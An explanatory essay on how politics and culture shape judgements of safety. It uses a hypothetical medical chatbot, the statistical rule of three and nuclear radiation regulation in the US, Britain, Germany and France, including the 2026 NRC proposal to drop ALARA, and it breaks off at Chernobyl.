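# How politics and culture shape what counts as a safe AI deployment

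## What does it mean to call a technology safe, and who decides?

A technology counts as safe when people judge its remaining dangers small enough to permit its use. Engineers inform much of that judgement by estimating how often a machine or program will fail and how much damage the failure will do, but somebody with authority (a regulator, a minister, a court, a company's management) still has to decide how small is small enough. Since the late 1960s, scholars of risk have disagreed about how much safety depends on engineering and how much on the politics and habits of the people around it. They worked out their positions in arguments about power stations, chemicals and genetically modified crops, and the dispute now extends to artificial intelligence (AI).

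Applied to AI, the argument concerns deployment, which means putting an AI system into use by people or organisations outside the team that built it. Its proponents accept that safety depends on technical measures, the safeguards that developers build into a system or test on it, such as training, filters and evaluations. They add that safety also depends heavily on national politics, institutional culture and public norms, the widely shared expectations about what is proper, whether or not the law states them. This broad claim is hard to deny, but it can be tested only once "safe" is defined more exactly.

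### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Risk analysts usually define a risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. In 1978 a British government report estimated that, on an island in the Thames where a plant processed liquefied gas, there was a one in a thousand chance each year of a single accident killing more than 1,500 people. The philosopher Ian Hacking quoted the estimate in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. Multiplying the two numbers gives an average of at least 1.5 deaths a year. A stretch of road where three people die every two years has the same average. Few people would treat the plant and the road alike, and a minister could not decide from this calculation alone whether to close the plant, rebuild the road or leave both as they are.

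The minister lacks a judgement of acceptable risk, which is the level of risk that those with authority to decide are willing to permit. A safety standard turns such a judgement into a rule that a product or operator can pass or fail. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission of how societies make these judgements, concluded that no all-purpose number can express acceptable risk for a society, because people always accept a risk as part of a choice between options. A hazard may seem tolerable when the alternative is worse but reckless once a cheap substitute appears, even though its probability and severity have not changed.

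The distinction between estimate and decision is useful but imprecise. Fischhoff and colleagues found that debates become much clearer when participants try to separate facts from values, but that a complete separation is often impossible because people's values guide which facts they look for. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology policy, went further. Officials in the United States have long tried to keep "risk assessment" (the science) apart from "risk management" (the policy), but Jasanoff (2002), in *Citizens At Risk*, argued that values enter before the assessment starts, when somebody decides what the problem is. The review *Cultural Theory and Risk* points out that analysts who multiply probability by magnitude have also decided to reduce the largest risks first, though they rarely say so. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, raises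 a further problem with the European Union's AI Act. When nobody has yet seen the effects of a new technology in use, neither their probability nor their severity is known, so a regulator who labels it "high risk" has made a judgement without a calculation behind it.

### Four choices inside the word "safe"

Every verdict of "safe" contains at least four choices that measurement alone does not settle.

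To call a technology safe, someone has to choose which harms count. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) tested commercial language models, the programs behind chatbots, against ten written policies. The models averaged 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. A buyer worried about false claims would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the same products from one worried about impersonation. The exact percentages deserve little weight because Contreras sells the testing tool and used only 25 prompts for each policy. Some of the gap may also come from one set of prompts being harder than another.

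Analysts must choose how to measure safety. They can count deaths per year, per person exposed or per unit of benefit, and they can report the average case or the worst one. To get a single figure, they must also put different kinds of harm on one scale. Fry, drawing on the legal scholar Julia Black, gives the example of a regulator who must weigh biodiversity loss against poverty, which have no common unit.

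Two governments may agree on the harm and how to measure it but still set different limits, as governments have for radiation.

Last, someone must carry the burden of proof before a product is allowed into use: either the developer must show that it is safe, or the regulator must show that it is not. American law puts this burden on makers of drugs and pesticides, who need official approval before selling them. For genetically modified crops, however, the US government decided in 1986 that existing laws were adequate, reasoning that the new techniques extended older ones. This left critics to show why the crops needed special rules. The choice matters more when less is known about a product, because the side without the burden prevails if neither can prove its case.

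### One chatbot, three verdicts

A hypothetical medical chatbot holds 200 million conversations a year. It gives seriously harmful advice in one of every 10 million, or 20 times a year. It also catches 100 serious illnesses early each year by sending people to a doctor when they would otherwise have waited. Three national authorities receive these figures, and none disputes them.

One authority weighs harms against benefits. It approves the chatbot because 100 people would be better off and 20 worse off, and it would refuse only if it thought one case of harm outweighed five early diagnoses. Officials who reason this way can cite the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi, who complained in *Risk Within Reason* that society often gives too much weight to risks of commission compared with risks of omission. On their view, refusing the chatbot also harms people, namely the 100 whose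 illnesses would not be caught in time.

Another authority does not let benefits offset harm that the system itself causes. It compares only the 20 cases with a limit of, say, two a year, so the chatbot fails. Its officials reason that the 20 people harmed are different people from the 100 helped, that nobody asked the 20 whether they would take the risk, and that a surgeon who carelessly injures a patient cannot excuse it by pointing to five others who did well. Applied without exceptions, this rule would forbid many drugs and operations that injure some patients while helping far more, so in practice it needs a supplement such as informed consent or compensation.

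The remaining authority would tolerate a rate below one in 10 million, but it wants the developer to prove such a rate before release. Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how much testing this would take if testers see no failures. If the true failure rate is p and each conversation is an independent trial, the chance of n conversations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This chance is 5% when np is about 3. If the true rate were higher than about 3/n, n trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time, so testers who see no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/n.

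Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Surgeons tend to read a record without complications as proof that an operation is harmless, but after 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out only a death rate above 3%. For the chatbot, setting 3/n to one in 10 million gives n = 30 million conversations without a failure. A single failure raises the required number to about 47 million.

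The present chatbot would almost certainly fail the test. At its estimated rate, testers should expect three failures in 30 million conversations, with a 5% chance of having none. Even a version ten times safer would fail the test about one time in four. If a clinician needs two minutes to judge each conversation, reviewing all 30 million would take a million hours, or some 500 years of full-time work. Once the chatbot is on the market, its users generate that many conversations in 55 days. An authority that insists on proof before release therefore comes close to banning the chatbot, while one that lets the developer gather the proof from live use exposes the public to about three serious injuries.

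The rule can also understate risk. It assumes that the trials resemble real use and that failures occur independently, but one misunderstanding in a language model can cause failures in thousands of similar conversations, and invented test questions may miss what frightened patients actually type. Strictly speaking, a developer who changes the model has to start counting again. The rule can overstate risk when officials use it to compare options. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a statistical paper on the method, warns that combining such upper bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the intended 5%. An authority that compared the chatbot's upper bound with a telephone helpline's average record would be judging the chatbot by a more cautious figure than the helpline.

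More evidence would resolve only part of the disagreement. If the developer found a cheap way to demonstrate a rate of one in 100 million, it would satisfy the authority that demands proof, and the expected harm would also fall to the limit of two cases a year. At the present rate, however, more data would not reconcile the officials who offset harms against benefits with those who refuse to, because they already agree on every number. The numbers also depend on judgement, since somebody had to decide which advice was "seriously" harmful and whether an early diagnosis that led to a needless operation belonged among the 100 successes.

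### Where the argument came from

Writers on risk commonly date the modern field to 1969, when the engineer Chauncey Starr published "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" in *Science*. Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from behaviour. He treated the deaths that society already tolerated as evidence of how it balanced danger against benefit, and used the death toll of conventional power stations as a benchmark for nuclear ones. His best-known result, as summarised in Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"*, was that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones. For example, people will accept a level of risk from skiing that they would not accept from a nearby factory.

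Starr's method left engineers to infer what society wanted from the risks people already put up with. But people may have put up with a risk because they had no say in it or didn't know about it, so their tolerance doesn't show that they accepted it. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, noted that analysts could also survey people directly, and the two methods can give different answers. Fischhoff and colleagues called reliance on past precedent "bootstrapping" and compared it with leaving the decision to professional judgement and with formal analysis, in which analysts model the options and calculate the best one. None of the three gave a reliable answer, and each favoured particular interests, so Fischhoff and colleagues described the choice of method itself as "a political decision with a distinct message about who should rule". On this view, officials have no neutral procedure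 to rely on.

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that no society can attend to every danger, so each focuses on some and neglects others in a way that supports its way of life. They described a people in Zaire who lived with fever, leprosy and parasites but worried most about barrenness, bronchitis and lightning. They argued that Americans were selective in the same way. In their account, established institutions stay calm because they expect the future to resemble the past. Voluntary protest groups, they argued, have trouble holding their members together and so need a vast, threatening evil outside the group, such as pollution.

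Hacking, who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books, enjoyed the anecdotes but found the theory behind them thin and hardly tested. His main objection, which is still the strongest, is that some pollution is real. The Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, believe that eating vegetables and then drinking milk endangers the cows. The practice does the cows no harm, whereas industrial pollutants do make people ill. Explaining why a group fears something doesn't settle whether the group is right, and Douglas and Wildavsky tended to skip that question.

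Jasanoff's work is more careful on this point because she compares countries whose experts had much the same science. She argues that these countries differ in civic epistemology, which *Civic Epistemologies* defines as the culturally specific ways in which the public expects a state to produce, test and use knowledge when it makes decisions. *Trading Uncertainties* (Jasanoff 2008) outlines three. Americans trust a claim that has survived open challenge by opponents, preferably one backed by numbers. The British look for demonstrations that ordinary people can see for themselves. Germans want to know that every relevant viewpoint was represented in the discussion.

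The countries differed in their policies as well as in what they usually accepted as proof. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) reports that by 2000 the United States produced about two-thirds of the world's genetically modified crops. Britain held a national debate, approved one crop and refused two. In 2004, Germany passed a law that set up a public register of such crops and made the farmers who grew them pay for contaminating a neighbour's field.

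It is unclear how much this proves. Britain was strict about genetically modified crops and permissive about embryo research, while American politics was nearly the reverse, so a difference in overall caution cannot explain the pattern. Jasanoff's explanation accounts for both technologies, but she fitted it to three countries after the outcomes were known. Particular events also had a large influence. Shortly before the crops arrived, British officials' assurances that "mad cow" disease could not pass to humans proved wrong. Not every institution accepted that each country may judge evidence in its own way. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the European Union had maintained an unlawful moratorium on modified products, and that several member states had banned approved products without the risk assessment that the treaty required.

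### Three strengths of the argument

Writers who say that safety is "political" or "cultural" may mean any of three things, and evidence for the mildest is often made to serve for the strongest. The mildest is that politics sets the standard:

1. A verdict of "safe" requires choices about which harms count, how to measure them, where the limit lies and who bears the burden of proof.
2. Measurement informs these choices but does not settle them.
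3. Those who do settle them answer to political pressures, including the national interest (what a government takes to be good for its country's security, economy or standing) and public norms.
4. Therefore politics helps to determine what counts as safe.

The chatbot example establishes the second premise as a matter of logic, but the third is an empirical claim that could be false. It would be much weaker if very different kinds of governments, working separately from the same data, repeatedly reached the same limits and rules of proof, or if their disagreements faded as the data improved. Agreement that came from copying another government's rules or bargaining over a treaty would not weaken it, because copying and bargaining are themselves political.

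A stronger version holds that politics and culture also decide whether technical measures get used and kept up. The argument is that most safeguards need people to install, maintain and obey them, and how faithfully people do so depends on the institutions they work in. Three terms describe the usual ways this goes well or badly. Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger when safety competes with other goals. Normalisation of deviance is the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety rule because earlier departures did no visible harm. The statistical rule of three shows why this mistake is easy to make. Staff who have skipped a check 300 times without incident have shown only that skipping it leads to disaster less than about one time in 100. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it should supervise,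 and existing rules go unenforced.

This version would be hard to defend if well-run and badly run organisations with the same equipment had the same accident record. It is also weaker wherever engineers build a safeguard that works without anyone's cooperation. A fair test requires measuring culture before the accident, because an investigator who infers a bad culture from the wreckage and then cites that culture as the cause is reasoning in a circle.

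Neither technical measures nor politics and culture account for a fixed share of a deployment's safety, because the effect of each depends on the other. This is a problem for the strongest claim about politics and culture, which is that they matter more than technical measures. Suppose a chatbot used in clinics would harm 200 people a year without its filter, and the filter prevents nine in ten of those cases, leaving 20. If the clinics switch the filter off for half of all conversations, the figure rises to 110. A researcher who compares careful clinics with careless ones, all equipped with the same filter, will attribute the whole difference to the clinics' habits. Another who compares careful clinics with and without the filter will attribute the whole difference to engineering. Both will have measured correctly, since each varied one factor while holding the other fixed.

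The claim can still be tested within a particular industry and period by asking whether equipment or institutions account for more of the change in deaths, given the range of each that existed there. Its defenders would need cases in which the harm changed substantially when institutions changed but equipment stayed the same. The claim would fail if accidents fell steeply and by similar amounts wherever operators adopted the same new equipment, regardless of the country's politics or the habits of the people running it.

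## Why do countries judge the same radiation and the same reactors differently?

Nuclear power is a good test of the argument because regulators have been setting limits for decades from largely the same evidence. International committees of scientists pool studies of radiation and cancer that any government can read. Yet regulators have set different limits, and among governments with similar reactors, some have decided to build more, some to keep the ones they have and others to shut them all down.

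### From a judgement to a number

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, published a policy statement on safety goals. The commissioners first said that a nuclear plant should not add significantly to the risks its neighbours already face, then defined "significantly" in numbers. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in any other kind of accident. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

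Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year at the time, and cancer killed about 2 in 1,000. Taking 0.1% of each rate gives an annual risk of 1 in 2 million for accident deaths and 1 in 500,000 for cancer deaths. The death rates could be measured, but the commissioners had to choose the 0.1%, and the data did not rule out 1% or 0.01%. Their method also makes the acceptable risk from reactors depend on unrelated dangers, so the same percentage would permit a higher risk in a country with more dangerous roads.

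In *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised in 1992), Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which then oversaw its nuclear sites, instead proposed limits on the annual risk of death. The limit was 1 in 1,000 for workers from their jobs and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public from any large industrial plant. For a new nuclear station, the public limit was stricter, at 1 in 100,000. Officials would regard a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between that level and the limit, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth.

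Neither the United States nor Britain is plainly stricter, because they differ on how to measure the risk and on what the operator has to prove, two of the four choices behind any verdict of "safe". The American cancer goal is one-fifth of the British ceiling for a new station, but it applies to the average person within ten miles, and the risk at the fence can be much higher than that average. The British ceiling applies to the people most at risk. An operator who meets it must still show that further reductions would not be worth their cost, whereas the NRC uses its goals mainly to judge whether its own rules are strict enough.

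### A model for doses too small to study

Day-to-day radiation rules limit doses, and officials need a model to estimate the risk from a given dose. Scientists measure doses in sieverts or millisieverts (mSv, thousandths of a sievert), while American documents use the rem, which equals 10 mSv. The average American receives about 6 mSv a year, roughly half from natural sources such as radon and half from medical scans, according to Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025).

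Under the linear no-threshold model, the added risk of a fatal cancer is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero:

added lifetime risk = 5% × dose in sieverts

The coefficient of 5% per sievert comes from the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, an American scientific body, and the NRC used it in its 2026 proposal to rewrite US radiation rules. On this model every dose carries some risk, in proportion to its size, so 100 mSv adds half a percentage point to a person's chance of dying of cancer and 1 mSv adds 0.005 points.

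The evidence that radiation causes cancer is strong at high doses. Among atomic bomb survivors, cancer deaths rise in proportion to dose down to about 100 mSv. Below that level, any cancers caused by radiation are hard to distinguish from the rest, since about 20% of Americans die of cancer anyway. If a career of exposure raised that figure to 20.4%, researchers would need to follow about 160,000 exposed people and as many comparable unexposed people until they died to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, slightly heavier smoking in the exposed group could produce the same difference.

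Reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, argued in July 2025 that the model exaggerates the danger. According to Reason, they concluded that studies had generally not shown statistically significant harm from doses below 100 mSv received slowly. This is weak evidence for a safe threshold, because a conclusive study would need a very large number of people. Two much larger projects, the International Nuclear Workers Study and the Million Person Study, are still running. Their published results so far support a linear relation between dose and risk for some cancers, even at low doses, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026).

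Specialists have less confidence in the linear model than its place in law suggests. E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026) cites a survey of radiation protection experts in which 3% believed the model was accurate and 73% thought the evidence at low doses was inconclusive. Regulators can still have good reason to use it. When the NRC last overhauled its rules, in 1991, it acknowledged that the effects of very low doses were not firmly established, but adopted the model as a matter of policy in the absence of convincing evidence for a threshold. In effect, it put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed that a small dose was harmless.

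Under the model, any reduction in dose lowers risk, so even a worker below the legal limit would benefit from a lower dose. Regulators therefore also require operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, a principle the NRC's predecessor introduced in 1971. The word "reasonably" allows operators to consider cost, so ALARA has never required the lowest dose physically possible.

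### What the limits permit

The 5% coefficient puts dose limits on the same scale as the American goals and British ceilings. For each dose limit, the table shows how much one year of exposure at that limit would add to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer.

| Rule | Risk of death per person per year |
|---|---|
| US limit for workers (50 mSv) | 1 in 400 |
| International advice for workers (20 mSv on average) | 1 in 1,000 |
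| British ceiling for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| British ceiling for the public, any large plant | 1 in 10,000 |
| US limit for the public (1 mSv) | 1 in 20,000 |
| British ceiling for the public, new nuclear station | 1 in 100,000 |
| US goal for cancer near a plant | 1 in 500,000 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| US goal for accident deaths near a plant | 1 in 2,000,000 |

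The first two rows show regulators reaching different decisions based on the same science. Around 1990 the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of specialists, cut its recommended limit for workers from 50 mSv a year to an average of 20. The European Union adopted 20 mSv. The NRC kept 50, citing its regulatory experience, and in 2012 its commissioners rejected a staff recommendation to prepare the case for a lower limit.

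The gap between a limit and an ordinary dose is large. Over 40 years, a worker who receives 2 mSv a year accumulates 80 mSv, which adds 0.4 percentage points to a 20% chance of dying of cancer. A worker who receives 50 mSv a year accumulates 2,000 mSv, which adds 10 points. Both stay within the American limit every year. Adults are somewhat less sensitive than the population as a whole, so both risk figures are probably a little high, but the ratio of 25 to 1 follows directly from the model.

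In 1991 the NRC justified its limit of 50 mSv a year by comparing radiation workers' cancer risk with the risk of death in other industries. The average American worker has a roughly 1 in 30,000 chance of dying from an injury at work each year. A worker who received 50 mSv every year would face a risk about 75 times higher, so the comparison supports the limit only if nearly all workers receive far less. The ALARA rule requires operators to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, even when they are already below the limit, so the proposal to remove it matters even though the limit would stay at 50 mSv.

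### How the United States came to propose dropping ALARA

The NRC had refused to drop ALARA only a few years earlier. In 2015 petitioners asked it to abandon the linear model, remove ALARA and double the dose limit for workers, partly on the theory that small doses of radiation are good for people. The NRC rejected the petitions in *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021), finding no compelling evidence for the theory. Petitioners also complained that ALARA had become ruinously expensive, and the NRC replied that the principle required only reasonable measures.

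In Executive Order 14300, issued on 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump set a goal of expanding American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. He also ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA and to consider fixed limits in their place. Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the order described the existing approach as lacking a "sound scientific basis".

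The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors and those in its pilot programme for private companies, moved first. Its officials rewrote a set of safety directives and shared them with companies before the public saw them, according to NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026). On 9 January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright initialled a memo on ending the department's use of ALARA. Camacho reports in *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects* (2026) that the memo gave the change "high" urgency for the companies in the pilot programmes.

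A week later a department spokesperson told Exchange Monitor that ALARA standards "have not been removed or modified". The memo had removed the principle from all the department's directives and regulations, but *NRC Mulls Changes to Radiation Safety Requirements* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the department was still considering specific changes in March. Wright had probably approved the removal before his staff finished rewriting the rules. By July the department had stopped using ALARA, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026).

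The NRC has to consult the public before it changes a rule, but it drafted its proposal in private. In a February letter to state radiation officials, NRC Chairman Ho Nieh (2026) explained that work on the agency's rules was "currently nonpublic" because another of Trump's orders had placed them under White House review. The NRC released the proposal on 1 July 2026 and formally published it on 15 July.

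The proposal only partly follows Trump's order, and the NRC disagreed with him on the science. It reaffirmed the linear model as the most appropriate one available, though the model would now be only a "partial basis" for the rules. It also declined to set a threshold below which doses are treated as harmless, because scientists have not agreed on one. According to an analysis the NRC cites, any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv, far below the annual limit for workers.

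The NRC would nevertheless delete ALARA from its regulations and replace it with a "graded approach", in which set doses trigger set duties. Employers would have to train workers expected to receive more than 1 mSv a year and individually monitor those expected to receive more than 5 mSv. Both duties already exist (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026, *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*). Under planned guidance, an operator could decline any further protection that cost more than $5,200 for each rem avoided, or $520 per mSv.

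For the worker at 50 mSv, cutting the dose to 2 mSv would avoid 48 mSv a year, worth about $25,000 at the guidance's price. If extra shielding or a robot cost more than that per worker each year, the operator would have an accepted reason not to buy it. The same price implies spending up to about $10 million to prevent one expected cancer death. Operators could already weigh costs under ALARA, but they could not stop reducing doses just because further cuts exceeded a published price.

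### Clearer rules or a lower bar?

Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) quotes Nieh comparing ALARA to a road with a limit of 55 miles per hour and a second rule telling motorists to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. He argued that nobody would know whether that meant 50 or 25. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, also criticises ALARA, saying that in practice it often means minimising doses regardless of the benefit. The NRC found that operators vary widely in how much they will pay to avoid a given dose, and that they generally pay well above its own benchmark.

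These are good reasons to clarify ALARA, as several critics want. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, both told the Associated Press that the NRC could improve or clarify the principle (Fortune, 2026). The NRC considered clarifying it but decided that a clarification would not last. It did not explain why it could not use the $5,200 price to define "reasonable" under the existing rule.

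In *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, Nieh argues that the NRC is not lowering safety standards because dose limits for workers and the public stay the same. The standard annual limits do stay the same, but Nieh leaves out several other changes. A worker could receive up to 100 mSv in one year if the total over five years stayed within 250 mSv. Operators could apply for higher public limits case by case, without the present cap of 5 mSv. The NRC would also raise the level at which a plant's radioactive emissions require corrective action from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. The NRC calculates that 70 years of exposure at the new level would add about 9 fatal cancers per 10,000 people, compared with 3.5 at the old level.

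These risks are still small, and neighbours' actual doses are usually far lower. An NRC official said at a public meeting that plants would still have to monitor emissions down to zero (ASNT, 2026). Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, worries more about workers. She told Nuclear News that she likes the graded approach in principle but does not see how the NRC can let people exceed the annual limit without counting their lifetime dose. The worked example supports her concern, because the worker at 50 mSv a year never exceeds the annual limit in 40 years, and almost all the danger comes from the total dose.

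The NRC estimates that industry would save about $9.5 million a year, which Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, calls quite small compared with operating costs. He adds that workers might demand higher pay if their doses rose, which could cancel the savings. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026) objects that the NRC's draft analysis treats greater exposure as a benefit without calculating it. Savings may not be the main purpose, though. Nieh expects little change at existing plants but says that clearer rules would help companies design new, smaller reactors.

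Much of the demand for those reactors comes from artificial intelligence. The NRC lists global competition in AI among the reasons for "urgent action", and Nieh has said that AI, data centres and industrial growth are driving an urgent need for electricity. This changes what the country gives up by building reactors slowly, which is a legitimate part of deciding which risks to accept, but it doesn't change how much cancer a given dose causes. It is also a matter of national interest, and the NRC, which was set up to judge safety, has now made it part of the case for a safety rule.

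Between 2021 and 2026, the NRC reversed its policy but kept its scientific model. Kriha and colleagues, lawyers who advise the industry, say that little new scientific evidence had appeared. Practical experience may account for part of the reversal, but the NRC had already heard and rejected the complaints about cost. The new factors were a presidential order and urgent demand for electricity. This is close to the test that the argument about politics needs, a change in politics without a change in evidence.

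The reversal is not yet law, because the NRC had not issued a final rule by late November 2026. Trump's order required final rules by 23 November, but in September the NRC was planning to issue this one on 17 February 2027, according to a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that favours new reactors. Lyman argues that the NRC skipped the technical study that usually supports such a change, which could leave the rule open to a court challenge.

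### Germany closes its reactors and France plans more

Germany and France share a European system of radiation protection and apply the same dose limit to workers. Differences in radiation limits therefore cannot explain why Germany closed its reactors while France plans to build more.

A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens wrote a gradual phase-out of nuclear power into German law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in late 2010, then reversed that decision within months, after the Fukushima accident in Japan. The government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors and required the others to close by 2022. Its technical advisers had found German plants better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. Merkel also appointed an ethics commission whose members included clergy and the sociologist Ulrich Beck.

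Some members of that commission refused to weigh the probability of a nuclear disaster against its damage, because they thought the damage could be unlimited. Others were willing to do so but believed Germany had safer ways to make electricity. Both groups recommended phasing out nuclear power within a decade. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused a gas crisis.

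France responded to the 1973 oil shock by building a large fleet of reactors, which now supply about two-thirds of its electricity. Its politicians also wavered over nuclear power. A 2015 law required the nuclear share to fall to 50% of electricity by 2025. The government later postponed the target to 2035, and parliament abolished it in 2023, a year after President Emmanuel Macron announced plans for six new reactors.

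In a 2019 working paper, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost of Germany's decision. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly power plant records to predict how much each plant would generate under given conditions. They then ran the model as if the closed reactors were still running and compared the result with what had happened. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

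Their working paper attributed about 1,100 extra deaths a year to the resulting air pollution and put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from those deaths. Their 2022 journal version lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Both figures far exceeded their estimates of what Germany gained from avoiding accidents and nuclear waste.

Under the linear model, reactors would have to give every German an extra dose of about 0.27 mSv a year to cause as many fatal cancers as the 1,100 deaths. According to figures in Reason, people living within a few miles of an American plant receive about 0.001 mSv a year from it. Routine emissions therefore cannot justify the closures on health grounds, and the case for closing the plants has to rest on accidents, waste or something the economists did not count.

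The estimate has weaknesses. Nobody can identify the 1,100 people, because the figure comes from applying a general relation between pollution and death to small changes in exposure across a large population. Anyone who rejects that kind of reasoning for radiation should be wary of it here too. The estimate also depends on what Germany would have built if it had kept its reactors. If the phase-out made voters more willing to pay for wind and solar power, a comparison that holds renewables fixed overstates the harm. Finally, some people, including some members of the ethics commission, refuse to average a catastrophe with other outcomes, so an average cost will not persuade them.

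### Culture, cost or energy security

Scholars who apply Douglas and Wildavsky's cultural theory to nuclear regulation argue that a country's culture explains how strictly it regulates. They expect a society that trusts central authority and technical elites to tolerate reactors, and one with strong egalitarian movements to see them as contamination that powerful institutions impose on everyone else. France and Germany seem to fit this pattern. French state engineers planned the nuclear programme with little public debate, while German citizens' groups began occupying reactor sites in the 1970s.

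Culture changes too slowly to explain fast policy reversals by itself. German culture did not change between late 2010 and the spring of 2011, and American culture did not change fundamentally between the NRC's refusal in 2021 and its proposal in 2026. France voted to reduce nuclear power's share of its electricity, then voted to abandon that target within eight years. At most, culture can explain why an accident or a shortage pushes one country further than another.

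Energy security explains more of the timing. France had little coal or oil of its own when it began building, while Germany had plenty of coal. The current American changes coincide with a surge in demand for power. Belgium, which had legislated a phase-out in 2003, postponed it after Russia invaded Ukraine and repealed it in 2025. But energy security doesn't explain why Germany kept its last reactors running for only a few extra months during the gas crisis. Cost doesn't explain that choice well either, since reactors produce fairly cheap electricity once their owners have paid for them. The long history of German opposition to nuclear power, and a Green party in government that had grown out of it, explain the choice better.

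Culture may also partly explain the form that rules take. Jasanoff describes Americans as trusting numbers that hold up when opponents challenge them, which fits the NRC's dislike of a word as open to dispute as "reasonably". British inspectors have worked with a similar phrase for decades. But the US also used ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") for half a century, and in 2025 a taskforce appointed by the British government complained that British nuclear regulation had become disproportionately cautious, so the complaint is evidently not limited to one culture.

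These cases cover few countries and have several plausible causes, so they cannot show how much of the difference between countries is due to culture. Researchers would have to survey attitudes to authority and equality in many countries before an accident or a fuel shortage, so that they don't infer a country's culture from its protests. They would then have to test whether those attitudes predicted the response after accounting for fuel supplies and costs.

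## Did national culture cause Chernobyl and Fukushima?

Official investigators blamed the two worst nuclear power accidents, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011, on the country as well as the plant. A Soviet commission concluded in 1991 that the Chernobyl reactor fell so far short of safety rules that it could run only in a country with an inadequate safety culture. In 2012 the chairman of Japan's parliamentary inquiry called Fukushima a disaster "Made in Japan".

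Each accident had a physical cause (what made the reactor fail), an organisational cause (why the people who designed or ran it left it vulnerable) and a political cause (why no outside authority made them fix it). National culture could have contributed to the organisational and political causes, but so could a weak regulator or a badly run company.

### Chernobyl's shutdown button

The fullest official account of Chernobyl is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), written by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. It is usually called INSAG-7, after the group, and includes the Soviet commission's report as an annex.

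Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design that uses graphite to sustain the chain reaction and ordinary water to cool the core. The water also absorbs some neutrons, so when it boils into steam the reaction can speed up and make more steam. Operators can normally keep up because a small share of the neutrons, under 1%, emerge late. If boiling adds more reactivity than that delayed share, power multiplies within fractions of a second. The designers had calculated that losing all the cooling water would add at most twice the delayed share before the reaction died away. In Soviet calculations from 1980 onwards, the loss added about five times the delayed share and the reaction did not die away.

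The emergency shutdown system also had a flaw. Each control rod had a neutron absorber with a length of graphite beneath it. When operators raised a rod all the way, 1.25 metres of water filled the channel below the graphite. Lowering the rod fully took 18 seconds, and for the first few seconds the graphite replaced that water and sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core.

On the night of the accident, staff were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it coasted to a stop. The reactor's power had collapsed before the test, and they pulled out nearly all the control rods to raise it again. The equivalent of six to eight rods remained in the core, although the rules required 15. Later calculations showed that with seven in the core, lowering the others to shut down the reactor would add reactivity for the first eight seconds. *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986*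 (1986), the minutes of a meeting of the Soviet leadership, places the explosion about six seconds after the command to shut down. The IAEA group thought the rods had probably been decisive, though it could not be certain what started the surge.

### What the operators did not know

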